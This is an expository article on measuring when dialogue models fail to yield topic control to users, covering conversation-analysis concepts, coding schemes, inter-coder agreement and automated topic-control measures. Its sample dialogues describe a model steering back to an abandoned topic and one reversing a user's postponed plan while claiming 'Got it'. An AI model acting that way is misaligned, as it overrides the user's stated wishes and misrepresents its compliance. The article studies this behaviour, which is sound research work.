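# Measuring when dialogue models fail to yield topic control to users

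## Topics, redirections and how to count them

Dialogue models are computer programs, now mostly large language models, that converse with people in text or speech. Topic control is the power to decide what a conversation covers next. Between people, it usually passes back and forth without comment. A dialogue model, however, may keep control when the user tries to change the subject, correct the course of the conversation or end it. The model may return to the old subject, repeat an offer the user has ignored, or answer a goodbye with another question.

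Measuring that failure requires a precise account of what happens between one turn and the next. Conversation analysis offers a detailed one by studying how each turn in recorded talk shows the speaker's understanding of the turn before. The sociologist Harvey Sacks developed the field with Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson in the late 1960s and early 1970s. They transcribed recordings of everyday conversations, including the pauses and overlaps, and looked for the methods speakers use to make themselves understood. Their work does not directly provide a score for dialogue models, because they studied people talking to people and based their findings on close readings of single cases. Their successors have long disagreed about whether to code and count as well.

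### How talk holds together

A turn is one speaker's stretch of talk before another speaker takes over. "Is the shop open?" is a turn, and so is "Yes." Together they form an adjacency pair, which is two turns of matching types where the first makes the second expected. The second turn doesn't have to come immediately. For example, a customer orders a sandwich, the server asks "White or wholegrain?", the customer picks one, and then the server accepts the order. The inserted question delays the server's reply to the order, but it is still about the order because the server needs the answer to fill it.

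A reply also carries evidence of how its speaker understood the previous turn. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, shows how much a single word can reveal. Someone who answers "How are you?" with "Fine" treats the previous turn as finished, as a question, and as the kind of question that wants a brief report rather than a story. If the first speaker then says "That's good", that turn shows how they understood "Fine". Analysts can therefore work from the transcript without guessing at states of mind, and can describe how a dialogue model's reply treated the user's turn without deciding whether the model understands anything.

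Repair is the set of practices by which speakers deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding, as when someone says "Tuesday, sorry, Wednesday", or a listener asks "Who?" after an unfamiliar name. Speakers and listeners clear up most trouble in the turn where it arises or in the next one. Sometimes the listener misunderstands without noticing, and their answer shows the misunderstanding. The first speaker can then correct the listener's reading of the earlier turn, which is called third-position repair. In one of Schegloff's recordings, from a civil defence headquarters, a press officer asks which ones are closed and which are open. The chief engineer starts pointing out shelters, and she tells him that she means the roads. In another, a therapist remarks that something is different from last week, a teenager agrees that the whole group was in hysterics last week, and the therapist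 says, "No, I mean Al."

Such repairs tend to open with "no" or "oh", often reject the misreading outright ("I don't mean that") and usually introduce the correction with "I mean". Schegloff points out that the opening "no" starts a repair and does not express disagreement, because the speaker goes on to rework their own earlier words. A program that searched chat logs for users saying "no" would count these repairs together with disagreements.

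Uptake is how much a reply builds on what the other speaker just said. After "I ran a race on Sunday", the reply "How far was it?" has high uptake, while "Nice. Are you free on Friday?" has very little. Researchers have developed formal scores for it.

Topic changes can be gradual or marked. In a gradual change the talk drifts, say from the tiles of Lisbon to kitchen tiles to what builders charge, and no single turn changes the subject. In a marked change the speaker signals the new topic, as in "Anyway, how's your mother?" Marked changes are far easier to find and count, though people can disagree about even these. Schegloff prints an exchange from a therapy group in which Roger asks whether everybody worries about their image as he does. Ken starts to answer with the standard formula for changing the subject, "Not to change the subject but", and Roger tells him not to change it. Ken protests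 that he is on the subject, switches to "not to interrupt you but", and describes how his mind wanders in class. Roger retorts that this has nothing to do with it. A speaker's wording and the other party's response are both evidence of a topic change, and they can conflict.

### Redirection, yielding and persistence

A redirection is a user turn that tries to change the topic ("Can we talk about something else?"), correct the direction of the conversation ("I asked about trains, not flights") or end it ("That's all, thanks"). A model yields when its reply moves to what the user asked for and drops the earlier line of discussion. It persists when it continues or returns to that line after a redirection, even if there is a good reason to.

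These definitions describe conduct and not motive, so they also count persistence that comes from misunderstanding. Attempts to end a conversation are especially easy to misread. In another of Schegloff's examples, two sisters, Agnes and Portia, have repeatedly failed to meet up. Portia says on the telephone that she will probably see Agnes one of these days, apparently as a first step towards hanging up. Agnes takes this as another complaint and starts making excuses, and Portia has to explain that she isn't asking her to come down. A model that replied as Agnes did would be counted as persisting, even though the cause was a misreading.

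A model can also reverse a user's redirection. Bensen (2026), in *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, gives an invented example in which a user flatly refuses to go back to a set of specifications, and the model replies that the user wants to dig into them again and praises the idea. Bensen also reports a real exchange from a coding session, in which the user had postponed a plan to rejoin a software framework. The model opened with "Got it" and then ruled the plan out. When Bensen showed this exchange to models from ten families, none of them identified the reversal without help. The evidence is thin, because Bensen worked from personal sessions, was the only judge of the answers and reworded the prompts along the way. Still, it is a reason for caution about any measure that accepts "Got it" as proof of yielding or relies on another model to code the replies.

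Justified persistence is persistence that somebody can defend by pointing to a risk to the user, a limit set by the operator (the company that deploys the model in its own product), or a comparable reason. For example, if a user mentions having taken a double dose of heart medicine and then asks for a film recommendation, most people would want the model to return to the dose. Similarly, an airline may instruct its booking assistant to discuss only travel, so the assistant follows a limit the passenger cannot see when it steers the conversation from poetry back to the booking.

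It is debatable how much such a defence covers. An operator's limit explains why the airline's assistant will not write a poem, but it does not obviously explain why the assistant tries again to sell a seat upgrade. A possible overdose warrants one more question and perhaps several, but it is more debatable whether a model should keep suggesting professional help after the user has refused it. Coders can see persistence in the transcript, but whether it was justified may depend on medical facts or on instructions that only the operator has. It therefore makes sense for coders to record the behaviour first and judge the reason separately. If they combine the two, a change in the operator's instructions will look like a change in how often the model yields.

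### A sample dialogue

This invented six-turn exchange illustrates the terms. In turn 1, the user asks, "What should I see in Lisbon?" In turn 2, the model replies, "The castle and the tile museum. Shall I plan day one?" In turn 3, the user asks, "Can we work on my wedding speech instead?" In turn 4, the model replies, "Happy to help with the speech! First, shall we settle day one in Lisbon?" In turn 5, the user says, "Leave Lisbon. Help me with the speech." In turn 6, the model asks, "How long should it be?"

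The user first redirects the conversation in turn 3, marking the change of topic with "instead", and redirects it again in turn 5. The model offers to plan day one in both turn 2 and turn 4, but only the offer in turn 4 is persistence, because the user had not yet tried to change the topic by turn 2. The turn 4 offer counts despite the cheerful sentence before it, because yielding requires the model to drop the earlier topic as well as accept the new one.

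Turn 6 yields, although it contains no more of a speech than turn 4 does. Both turns end in a question, but only the one in turn 6 helps with the user's request. It asks how long the speech should be, much as "White or wholegrain?" asks for a detail needed to make the sandwich, whereas turn 4 asks about the plan for day one, which is irrelevant to a wedding speech. A coder who marked every question as a delay would score the two turns alike.

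Turn 5 comes where a third-position repair would, but it isn't one because the user has no misunderstanding to clear up. The model had already interpreted the request correctly in turn 4 ("Happy to help with the speech!"). The user repeats the demand and shuts down the old topic, without saying "I mean". Counting third-position repairs would therefore miss the problem in this dialogue.

On any ordinary reading, the model's persistence in turn 4 is mild and polite but unjustified. Leaving day one unplanned does no harm, and a limit on topics can't be the reason, because the model agrees to help with the speech. A human travel agent might want to finish one job before starting another, but no job was in progress here, because the user never took up the offer in turn 2.

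### The dispute over counting

Conversation analysts have a reputation for avoiding numbers, which Schegloff thought undeserved. In the interview *On conversation analysis*, he noted that his first published study in the field, from 1968, covered about 500 instances. He objected to careless counting. Schegloff (1993), in *Reflections on quantification in the study of conversation*, discusses three parts of a rate: the numerator, the denominator and the domain from which the data come. Each must be defensible. Kendrick (2017), in *Using Conversation Analysis in the Lab*, cites the same article for the view that researchers should identify and describe a phenomenon before quantifying it.

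In *Coding social interaction*, Stivers (2015) argued for going further and using formal coding, which sorts each instance of behaviour into one of a fixed set of categories. She conceded that coding risks a "massive reduction and flattening" of what people do, but argued that it can stay true to conversation analysis if the categories come from close study of cases. Coding also lets researchers investigate questions that close reading alone cannot answer, such as whether a practice is associated with speakers' age, attitudes or later outcomes. Whether one dialogue model persists more often than another is a question of the same kind.

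Macbeth's *CA and its heresies* rejects Stivers's approach, arguing that it turns conversation analysis, which has its own questions, into a technique for answering other people's. Macbeth quotes a later remark by Schegloff that putting a fragment of talk into a category is "a taxonomic act, not an analytic one", because the label leaves out how the speakers produced the event. Macbeth's main example is a 2017 study of listeners' eye blinks by Hömke, Holler and Levinson, who divided long blinks from short ones at 410 milliseconds and found that the long ones clustered after speakers' corrections of their own words. Macbeth objects that nothing in the talk shows that the speakers themselves distinguished a blink just above that line from one just below it.

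The objection is strongest where a category doesn't correspond to anything the participants do. It applies less to persistence than to blinks. When the user in the sample dialogue says "Leave Lisbon", the user treats turn 4 as a failure to do what turn 3 asked, and the coder's label follows that reaction. Stivers and Rossi (2025) argue more generally in *Finding codability* that coding is worth doing for conversation analysts only when it attends to how participants themselves treat the thing under study.

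Users do not always object when a model stays on a topic they have tried to leave, and some go along with it. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, cites a finding that someone starts a repair about once every 1.4 minutes in human conversation, and another that people start repairs less readily when they know they are addressing an artificial agent. If that reluctance extends to repeating a redirection, which seems likely but goes beyond the cited finding, then a user's failure to object is poor evidence that they are content. A measure that counted only protests would undercount the model's failures to yield.

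Coding also saves time. Healey, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *Negotiating shared understanding*, needed about twelve hours to select and analyse four examples of repair in the traditional way. Coding the same four with a simple chart of yes-or-no questions took less than an hour, including instruction. For 76 examples that conversation analysts had already published, the chart gave the published classification 75% of the time. That error rate may be tolerable for a coarse comparison between large sets of conversations, but it is too high for judging a single exchange.

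### What to divide by

Schegloff's three headings directly affect how to measure persistence, starting with the denominator, which has to be the number of redirections. The sample dialogue contains one persistent reply, which is one in six turns, one in three of the model's turns, or one in two redirections. If the user asked ten more questions about Lisbon before turn 3 and the model answered each, the first figure would drop to one in 26 and the second to one in 13. The third would stay the same, because the model would have treated the user's redirections exactly as before. Most turns in most conversations give a model no opportunity to persist, so a rate per turn mainly reflects how often users want to change course.

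Even that denominator has a flaw, because each time the model persists, it can lead to another redirection. If the model had yielded in turn 4, the user would have needed only one redirection, and the score would have been zero out of one. A model that persists three times and yields on the fourth redirection scores three out of four. If the user gives up after the first attempt, the same model scores one out of one, so it looks worse with users who give up early than with those who keep trying. One remedy is to report first attempts separately and add the number of attempts that users needed. The result for the sample dialogue would then be persistence on the first attempt and two attempts to reach the speech.

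Counting the numerator requires rules for awkward cases. Clayman and Heritage (2025), in *Coding Social Interaction*, divide coding into four phases: developing the categories, deciding what will count as a codable case, testing and refining the scheme, and coding in earnest. They discuss incomplete and compound cases under the second phase. Turn 4 is a compound case because it both accepts the new topic and returns to Lisbon. Without a rule for such turns, coders will classify them according to their own sense of politeness. A bare refusal ("I can't help with speeches") needs its own category because it neither yields nor revives Lisbon. Coders also need to know how far ahead to look. If the model in the sample dialogue brought up day one again in turn 12, unprompted, it would be reviving the earlier line after having yielded.

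For the domain, researchers can take redirections from logs of real use or write them for a test. Kendrick treats the choice between natural and controlled data as a continuum, with separate dimensions for who takes part, what they do, where they do it and how the researcher records it. A scripted test gives a clear denominator because the tester knows exactly where each redirection falls, but it can leave out what people would do next in a real conversation. Kendrick recounts Schegloff's criticism of a laboratory study of how speakers correct themselves. The listeners had no way to start a repair, so it was uncertain how far the results applied to ordinary talk, where listeners can. Similarly, a test that sends turn 3, records turn 4 and stops can establish that the model persisted on the first attempt, but not whether "Leave Lisbon" would have worked.

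### Agreement between coders

A count is of little use if another person applying the same rules would get a different one. Suppose two coders read the same 100 replies to redirections. Coder A marks 20 as persistent, coder B marks 25, and both mark 15 of the same replies.

| | B: persistent | B: not persistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: persistent | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| A: not persistent | 10 | 70 | 80 |
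| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 70 = 85 replies, an observed agreement of 0.85. That sounds good until one asks how often they would agree by luck. If each coder scattered the same number of marks at random, both would mark a given reply with probability 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. Chance agreement is therefore 0.65. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

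κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.20 / 0.35 ≈ 0.57

Under the conventional bands that Healey and colleagues reproduce, a kappa of 0.57 is "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60) rather than "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80). It would also be below the average for every repair scheme in their survey that reports Cohen's kappa, since those averages range from 0.70 to 0.91. In the raw table, at least one coder marked 30 replies as persistent, but both coders marked only 15 of them. The model's persistence rate is therefore 30% if one coder's mark is enough and 15% if both must agree.

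The correction for chance matters most when the behaviour is uncommon. A coder who never marked anything would still agree with coder B on 75 replies out of 100, but kappa would be zero. The same number of disagreements also lowers kappa more when one category is rare. If A marked 50 replies and B marked 55, with 45 in common, observed agreement would again be 0.85, but kappa would rise to 0.70. Two studies with different base rates of persistence therefore can't be compared directly on kappa alone.

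Cohen's kappa handles only two coders at a time and only mutually exclusive categories, though Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more coders. Cohen's kappa also cannot detect a mistake that both coders make. If both took "Happy to help with the speech!" as yielding, they would agree about turn 4 but both be wrong by the definition.

Even careful coders sometimes disagree because the talk itself is ambiguous. In one of Healey and colleagues' German recordings, two students are designing a flat. One says "preferably square-shaped", the other says "The mirror", and the first replies, "No, the room." If "The mirror" is a check on what the first speaker meant, it starts a repair that "No, the room" completes. If it is a confident confirmation, no repair begins until the "No". Coders who differ over the second turn will therefore differ over the third.

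### Ratings, choices and engagement

Developers can also assess a dialogue model through three forms of preference-based evaluation, none of which requires coding its turns. They can ask people to rate a reply or a whole conversation, for instance from one to five, or to choose between two replies or two conversations. They can also measure engagement, meaning how long people keep talking to the model, on the assumption that people talk longer to models they like.

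Each form can miss what happened in turn 4. Someone rating the sample dialogue as a whole might reasonably give it four out of five, since the model was friendly and the user ended up with help on the speech. Someone choosing between the actual turn 4 and a brisk "How long should it be?" weighs warmth, usefulness and obedience together, and their vote does not record which of them decided it. Engagement measures may even give the failure a higher score. The conversation took six turns to reach the question about length, but would have taken four if the model had yielded at once, so a measure that rewards longer conversations would credit the model with the extra two.

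## Rules for who controls each turn in telephone help calls

Ratings and conversation length don't show who was in control when the model went back to day one in Lisbon. *Cues and control in Expert-Client Dialogues* (Whittaker and Stenton, 1988) gives rules for deciding this from a transcript, one turn at a time. Whittaker and Stenton recorded four telephone calls, totaling 450 turns, in which a client asked an expert for help with software. They sorted the utterances into four types, each with a rule for who is in control.

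| Type | What it covers | Who has control |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | Statements of fact, and "yes" or "no" as an answer | The speaker, unless the assertion answers a question |
| Command | Anything meant to make the listener act, including softened advice such as "What I would do if I were you is to relink X" | The speaker |
| Question | Requests for information, and paraphrases that invite the listener to confirm or deny | The speaker, unless the question directly follows the other person's question or command |
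| Prompt | "Yes", "uhu" and other utterances without content of their own | The listener |

The exceptions keep replies from counting as taking control. Someone who answers a question is following the questioner's topic, and someone who responds to a question with another question is usually asking what the first one meant. A prompt gives control to the listener because the speaker has chosen not to add anything. When a turn contains several utterances, only the last one determines who has control.

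In one call, the expert says that some items have moved to a common area, the client says "That's right", and the expert says "Yeah". The expert's assertion gives the expert control, and the client's prompt, "That's right", leaves the expert in control. The expert's prompt, "Yeah", then gives control to the client, who brings up two more items. Control changed less often than the speaker did, staying with one person for about eight turns on average.

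### How control changed hands

Whittaker and Stenton found 56 shifts of control. Before 21 of them, the person in control had just produced a prompt. Before another 15, that person had repeated something (6 times) or summed up (9 times), which also tells a listener that nothing new is coming. Whittaker and Stenton call the other 20 shifts, which had no such signal, interruptions, whether or not the speakers overlapped. Clients interrupted six times to contradict the expert or supply a missing fact, and experts took control back eight times after an objection or correction of that kind. The remaining six were requests for clarification.

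Words that supposedly mark a change of direction, such as "now", "so" and "well", were poor indicators of a shift in control. They accompanied only 21 of the 35 repetitions, summaries and interruptions, and appeared another 19 times where control did not shift. A program that searched chat logs for these words would miss many shifts and falsely report others.

Control is separate from topic under these rules, so Whittaker and Stenton asked five judges whether the topic had changed at each of the 56 shifts. According to the majority, 90% of the interruptions stayed within the topic, as did 57% of the shifts after prompts and 67% of those after repetitions or summaries. People seldom changed the topic by interrupting, and mostly waited until the other person had signalled that they were finished. In 19 of the 21 topics, the person who introduced the topic controlled more turns than the other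 person. Clients introduced all the early topics, while describing their problem, and experts introduced all the later ones.

The judges agreed less about topics than those percentages suggest. All five agreed at only 24 of the 56 shifts, four agreed at another 22, and the remaining ten were split three to two. Two judges picked at random would have agreed about 74% of the time. Corrected for chance, that gives a Fleiss's kappa of at most 0.47, and less if the judges reported a change at well under half of the shifts. Four calls are a small sample, and larger annotated corpora give a better estimate of how well people agree on topic boundaries. The judges also considered only the points where control had shifted, so they did not assess topic changes that a speaker made while keeping control.

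### The same rules in other conversations

*Mixed Initiative in Dialogue* (Walker and Whittaker, 1990) applied the rules to 1,862 turns. These included the original 450, as well as turns from calls to a radio programme about personal finance and from conversations in which an instructor told an apprentice how to assemble a plastic water pump. Some of the pump conversations were by telephone and others by keyboard.

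| | Financial advice | Software support | Pump, telephone | Pump, keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 474 | 450 | 714 | 224 |
| Turns the expert controlled | 60% | 51% | 91% | 91% |
| Shifts after a prompt | 38% | 38% | 45% | 28% |
| Shifts after a repetition or summary | 23% | 27% | 7% | 6% |
| Shifts by interruption | 38% | 36% | 48% | 67% |

An instructor who controls 91% of the turns isn't doing anything wrong, because the apprentice is there to be told what to do. Similarly, a person following a recipe with a dialogue model's help may want the model to lead almost throughout. A model's high share of control is therefore weak evidence that it failed to yield, unless we also know what the user was trying to do.

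The apprentices made 73% of the interruptions in the pump conversations, while clients made 29% of those in the advice calls. Walker and Whittaker attribute this to instructors who expect no contributions and leave no openings for them, so an apprentice with a problem has to break in. They also assume that people interrupt whenever they notice something wrong, so a lack of interruptions would be a sign that all is well. That assumption is plausible for a caller with a broken computer but riskier for chatbot users, given the evidence that people start repairs less readily with a machine.

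Pronouns offer a partial check on whether the speakers themselves recognised these segments of control. If a shift of control closes off a subject, "it" and "they" should rarely refer back across the shift. In the financial calls, they did so in 1 of 106 cases after a prompt, 3 of 36 after a repetition or summary, and 7 of 34 after an interruption. The higher rate after interruptions would be expected if interruptions usually deal with trouble in a subject that is still open.

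Some interruptions were very short. One caller mentioned "one third" of something, the host asked for a number, the caller gave it, and the host said "go ahead". The original rules cut this into three segments. Walker and Whittaker treated the host's question as a segment within the caller's segment, because the caller then carried on as before.

### Scoring the sample dialogue

Under the rules, a closing question gives control to the other person if it "directly followed" that person's question, but models often put a sentence in between. In turn 4 of the exchange about Lisbon, the model writes "Happy to help with the speech!" between the user's question and its own. The rules don't specify whether coders should compare whole turns, which would ignore that sentence, or adjacent utterances, which would count it.

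| Turn | Speaker | Type of last utterance | Control, comparing turns | Control, comparing utterances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Model | Question | User | Model |
| 3 | User | Question | Model | Model |
| 4 | Model | Question | User | Model |
| 5 | User | Command | User | User |

Comparing whole turns seems closer to the purpose of the exception, but it assigns control almost exactly backwards. In turn 3, the user tries to change the subject, but control goes to the model because the user's question follows the model's question. In turn 4, the model brings the conversation back to Lisbon, but control goes to the user because the model's question follows the user's question.

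Turn 3 could also be classed as a command, since that category includes indirect requests for action and "Can we work on my wedding speech instead?" is surely one. The user would then control turn 3. Turn 4 would still be assigned to the user, because a question that follows a command also leaves control with the other person. The user would therefore be counted as in control from turn 2 to turn 5, despite having to ask twice for the same thing.

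Comparing utterances gets turn 4 right, but for a bad reason. If the model had yielded with "Happy to help with the speech! How long should it be?", it would still have control, because the question follows the model's own sentence. Without that first sentence, the same question would leave control with the user.

### Why closing offers defeat the rules

The rule about last utterances makes sense for people on the telephone, since the end of a turn usually sets up what comes next. But if a model habitually ends its turns with an offer, its last utterance is the same type whatever it did earlier in the turn, so its score depends largely on the user's phrasing. If the user had responded to turn 2 with "I'd rather work on my wedding speech", a coder could treat that as an assertion. The model's question in turn 4 would then no longer follow a question or command, so the same turn would count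 as the model taking control.

Offers also remove the signals the callers used to exchange control. A model that always adds "Shall I...?" never says just "right" or stops after a summary. A user who wants to change the subject therefore has to interrupt, in Whittaker and Stenton's sense, even when the model has finished answering. Counting interruptions would make that user look unusually assertive.

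In *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (1997), Chu-Carroll and Brown partly solved this by separating task initiative from dialogue initiative. They objected that the earlier rules follow only one thread of control. Someone has the task initiative when they propose what should be done, and the dialogue initiative when they take the lead in establishing what both people believe. In their example, a student who wants to take a course asks who teaches it. An adviser who only names the teacher takes neither kind of initiative. One who replies that the student lacks a prerequisite takes the dialogue initiative, and one who also recommends another course takes both.

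This separates turn 4 from turn 6. "Shall we settle day one in Lisbon?" proposes something to do, so the model has the task initiative. "How long should it be?" asks for a fact that the user's task requires, so the user keeps the initiative. The model has the task initiative if *any* utterance in its turn proposes an action, so moving the offer to the middle of the turn wouldn't change the score. The offer in turn 2 also counts as task initiative, even though it isn't persistence, so the label needs a record of redirections alongside it.

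Chu-Carroll and Brown labelled 1,042 turns of conversations about planning rail freight. In about a quarter of them, one person held the dialogue initiative and another held the task initiative. Three coders reached a kappa of 0.69 on dialogue initiative but only 0.57 on task initiative, which matters more for turn 4. Part of the reason may be that one participant, the manager, had the task initiative in 96% of the turns, and kappa is hard to interpret when one category dominates. Testing the labels on conversations with a more even split would show whether the category itself is unclear.

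The same distinction appears in a recent automated test. *Collaborative Gym* (2024), a framework for evaluating how people and AI agents work together, includes a prompt for a language model to judge whether an utterance takes initiative. One of its positive examples is "Would you like to consider traveling on a different date?", so an offer can count even when it is worded politely. Requests for clarification don't count. But the prompt includes only the utterance itself, so the model can't take into account whether the user has just asked to talk about something else. It would judge the offers in turns 2 and 4 in much the same way.

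The original rules could be amended to handle such cases. Coders would score every utterance in a turn and classify requests by purpose, which makes turn 3 a command. When a speaker responds to a question or command with a question, control would stay with the other person only if the speaker needs the answer to do what that person asked. Under these rules, the user has control in turn 3, the model takes it in turn 4, and the user takes it back in turn 5. The user keeps control in turn 6 because the model needs the answer to its question about length to fulfill the request, as the radio host did with the question about the number.

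Even then, a model can take control without persisting with the old topic. After writing the speech, it might ask, "Shall I make it funnier?" It has taken control, because it doesn't need the answer to finish what the user requested, but it has stayed on the user's topic. To mark persistence, a coder must also find that the utterance belongs to the topic the user tried to leave. This requires some of the same judgement on which Whittaker and Stenton's judges disagreed. Agreement may be better here because the coder compares only one reply with one explicit request, but someone would have to test that.

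### Control as a relationship between turns

In the 1970s, the communication researchers Rogers and Farace developed a different approach, called relational control coding. Coders label each message one-up if it claims control, one-down if it accepts the other person's control, and one-across if it does neither. They base the label on the message's grammatical form and how it responds to the previous message. For example, an order or a change of topic is one-up, and an expression of support is one-down. Coders then examine pairs of adjacent messages. A one-up message followed by a one-down message is complementary, while two one-up messages in a row suggest a struggle for control.

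Coding turns in pairs suits this problem because yielding and persistence both describe how a reply relates to a redirection. The user's change of topic in turn 3 is one-up, and so is the order in turn 5. The code for turn 4 depends on how the coder divides it. "Happy to help with the speech!" is supportive and therefore one-down, but the return to Lisbon changes the topic again and is one-up. Coding the whole turn by its opening would record a struggle over the topic as cooperation.

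Coding choices can decide the outcome of a study. A comparison of Rogers and Farace's scheme with one by Ellis and colleagues found weak agreement on individual acts, even though both schemes rest on the same theory and are meant to measure the same thing. Much of the discrepancy arose because the schemes divide talk into different units and give different weight to grammatical form and practical function. Two coders using the same manual could agree closely without revealing this discrepancy.

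Initiative-response analysis, which Linell, Gustavsson and Juvonen introduced in 1988, scores each turn on how far it responds to what came before and how strongly it calls for a reply. *Communicative Analysis of Dialogical Interaction* (Borysov and Vasylieva, 2022) describes the procedure and applies it to telephone conversations from two novels. Coders put each turn in one of 18 categories, which lie on a six-point scale from wholly dependent on the other speaker to strongly proactive. A speaker's index is the median score of their turns, and the difference between two speakers' indices measures how unequal the conversation was.

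A median can obscure single persistent replies, but the method also produces four percentages for each speaker. One of them, the obliqueness coefficient, comes close to measuring persistence. It is the share of a speaker's turns that avoid the main content of the other person's last turn, for example by linking back to something the speaker said earlier, as the second half of turn 4 does. Another, the fragmentation coefficient, measures abrupt shifts to unrelated topics, so turn 3 would count against the user.

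The denominator of these percentages is all of a speaker's turns, so they have the same flaw as any per-turn persistence rate. Dividing the number of oblique replies by the number of redirections would easily correct this.

Borysov and Vasylieva also cite Linell and colleagues, who distinguished three kinds of dominance. A person can dominate by talking more, by introducing more of the subject matter, or by directing what the other person does while avoiding direction in return. Linell and colleagues called the third kind interactional dominance and considered it the crucial one. Automated measures mostly capture the first two.

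### Counting topics automatically

Strzalkowski, Broadwell and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Socio-Cultural Phenomena in Discourse*, built a program to estimate topic control in online group chats. It treats as a local topic any noun or noun phrase that somebody introduces and somebody later mentions again, whether by repetition, a synonym or a pronoun. For each participant the program calculates four things:

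- the share of local topics that the person introduced
- the share of later mentions that refer to those topics
- the cite score, which reflects how far *other* people took them up
- the average length of the person's turns

In a 90-minute chat among seven people choosing a job candidate, one participant introduced 23 of the 90 local topics and ranked highest on every index. Another introduced a middling number but also reached the top band for later mentions, so introducing many topics is different from introducing topics that last.

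Across three chats with 19 participants, the program placed people in the same one of five bands as human annotation did 80% of the time for topic introductions, but only 40% of the time for later mentions and cite scores. Later mentions were much harder to track because the program had to work out what each pronoun referred to, using fairly simple methods. Current language models are far better at that, so a new system may do better than the 40% achieved in 2010.

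Better software would not fix the problem in the sample dialogue. By this definition, the dialogue has three local topics. The user introduced Lisbon and the wedding speech, and the model introduced day one. Five of the six later mentions refer to the user's topics. The model takes up the user's topics three times, and the user never mentions day one. All three counts put the user in charge. Turn 4 adds to the user's lead because it mentions both the speech and Lisbon, and even "Leave Lisbon" counts as a further mention of Lisbon. Only turn length favours the model, at ten words a turn against the user's seven. Strzalkowski and colleagues interpret long turns as a sign that others are willing to yield the floor, but a chatbot can write at any length whether or not anyone yields the floor.

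*Modeling Topic Control to Detect Influence in Conversations using Nonparametric Topic Models* (Nguyen, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2014) instead estimates how likely each speaker is to change the topic. Its statistical model, SITS, treats a topic as a set of probabilities for words. Each speaker has their own probability, π, of starting a turn with a new mixture of topics. Otherwise, the mixture from the previous turn carries over. The words of the turn are then drawn from that mixture. Using only the words and speakers' names in a transcript, the software infers the topic changes and values of π that would best explain them, without anyone having to label topics beforehand.

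The results are mostly sensible. In the 2008 American presidential debates, the moderators had higher values of π than the candidates. In the vice-presidential debate, the moderator, whom commentators had criticised as passive, scored barely above the candidates. On the television programme *Crossfire*, the announcer scored 0.88 and audience questions 0.76. Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether topic changes could identify the people whom human coders had marked as influential. They counted each person's topic changes, giving less weight to people who often changed topic. On *Crossfire*, this method had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.74 for counting turns. The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms. On Wikipedia discussion pages, where conversations were shorter and had more participants, the same two methods scored 0.49 and 0.37.

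A dialogue model has so many conversations that there would be plenty of data for estimating its π, but the estimate would be hard to interpret. If SITS detected every topic change in the sample dialogue after the opening, it would count two by the user, in turns 3 and 5, and one by the model, which changed the topic back in turn 4. The user's count would be higher because the model refused to yield. A score for topic changes has to account for whether each change lasted.

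Larger automated comparisons must also account for how much normal control differs between a pump-assembly dialogue and an advice call. In *An Analysis of Mixed Initiative and Collaboration in Information-Seeking Dialogues*, Vakulenko, Kanoulas and de Rijke (2020) therefore use human conversations of the same type as the standard. They compare the vocabulary and kinds of utterance that each participant contributes, and report that departures from the human pattern predict the quality of human-machine dialogues. In *A Large-Scale Analysis of Mixed Initiative in Information-Seeking Dialogues for Conversational Search* (2021), they extended Walker and Whittaker's kind of analysis to more than 150,000 transcripts, using a program that labels each sentence by speaker, length, repeated words and whether it takes the initiative. They also obtained 560 online interviews in which professional librarians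 helped people find information.

A pattern drawn from whole conversations can look normal even when a few crucial replies are abnormal. The librarians' transcripts could support a closer comparison, limited to the points where a patron corrected the search, changed the subject or tried to leave. The share of these redirections after which the librarian returned to the earlier line of inquiry would give a human baseline for persistence.

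## Topic changes annotated in recorded human conversations

This kind of human baseline requires transcripts with the topic changes marked. Several research groups have marked them in Switchboard, a corpus of about 2,400 telephone conversations in American English between strangers. The callers chose a subject from a list of about 70, an automated operator connected them, and they could leave the subject whenever they liked.

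### Transitions in Switchboard

Soni, Spillane and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Topic Transition in Dialogue*, annotated 215 randomly chosen Switchboard conversations (20,566 turns). They treated a topic as a stretch of talk "about the same thing". Annotators identified each topic, reading the whole conversation if necessary, and marked where a new one began. Other labels covered the start and end of talk on a topic, greetings and goodbyes, and failed transitions. Abrupt and gradual changes shared one label, so a move from recycling to recycling programmes counted as a transition.

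Conversations averaged 96 turns and, according to a 2021 version of the paper, eight topic changes. Soni and colleagues conclude that one participant usually leads the topic changes, because in about 62% of conversations one person made at least two more than the other. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a gap of two or more would also appear in roughly 60% of conversations with five to thirteen topic changes, the usual range here, if a coin toss decided who made each one. In a few conversations the gap was much larger, up to 16, so some callers did dominate.

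The study's headline result for automatic detection of topic transitions is one program's precision of 0.91, where precision is the share of a program's marks that are correct. The program's recall, the share of true cases it found, was only 0.50. Both figures are averages over two classes, turns that change the topic and turns that don't. A program that never marked a transition would also have an average recall of 0.50, because it would find every continuation and no transitions. The program with 0.91 precision therefore probably found very few transitions. XLNet, a neural language model, had the best balance, with a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.61.

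Two annotators reached a kappa of 0.64, but they compared their work on only five conversations, which at the average rate would contain about 40 transitions. Kappa is easier to picture as the chance that one coder confirms another's mark. If both coders mark the same share *p* of turns, that chance is

*p* + κ(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 8/96 ≈ 0.083 and κ = 0.64, the chance that a second annotator would also mark a transition marked by the first is 0.083 + 0.64 × 0.917 ≈ 0.67. If the kappa covers only transitions and not the other labels, the second annotator would reject about one transition in three and mark a similar number elsewhere.

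The definition of a topic transition is a bigger problem for measuring persistence than the level of agreement between annotators. The guidelines count a transition when one speaker introduces a new topic and the other contributes to it or acknowledges it. This is reasonable for describing conversations, since a subject that nobody else takes up hardly becomes a topic, but it leaves out failed attempts to change the subject. If a user tried to change the subject ten times and the model followed six times, annotators would record six transitions, the same number as for a user who tried six times and always succeeded.

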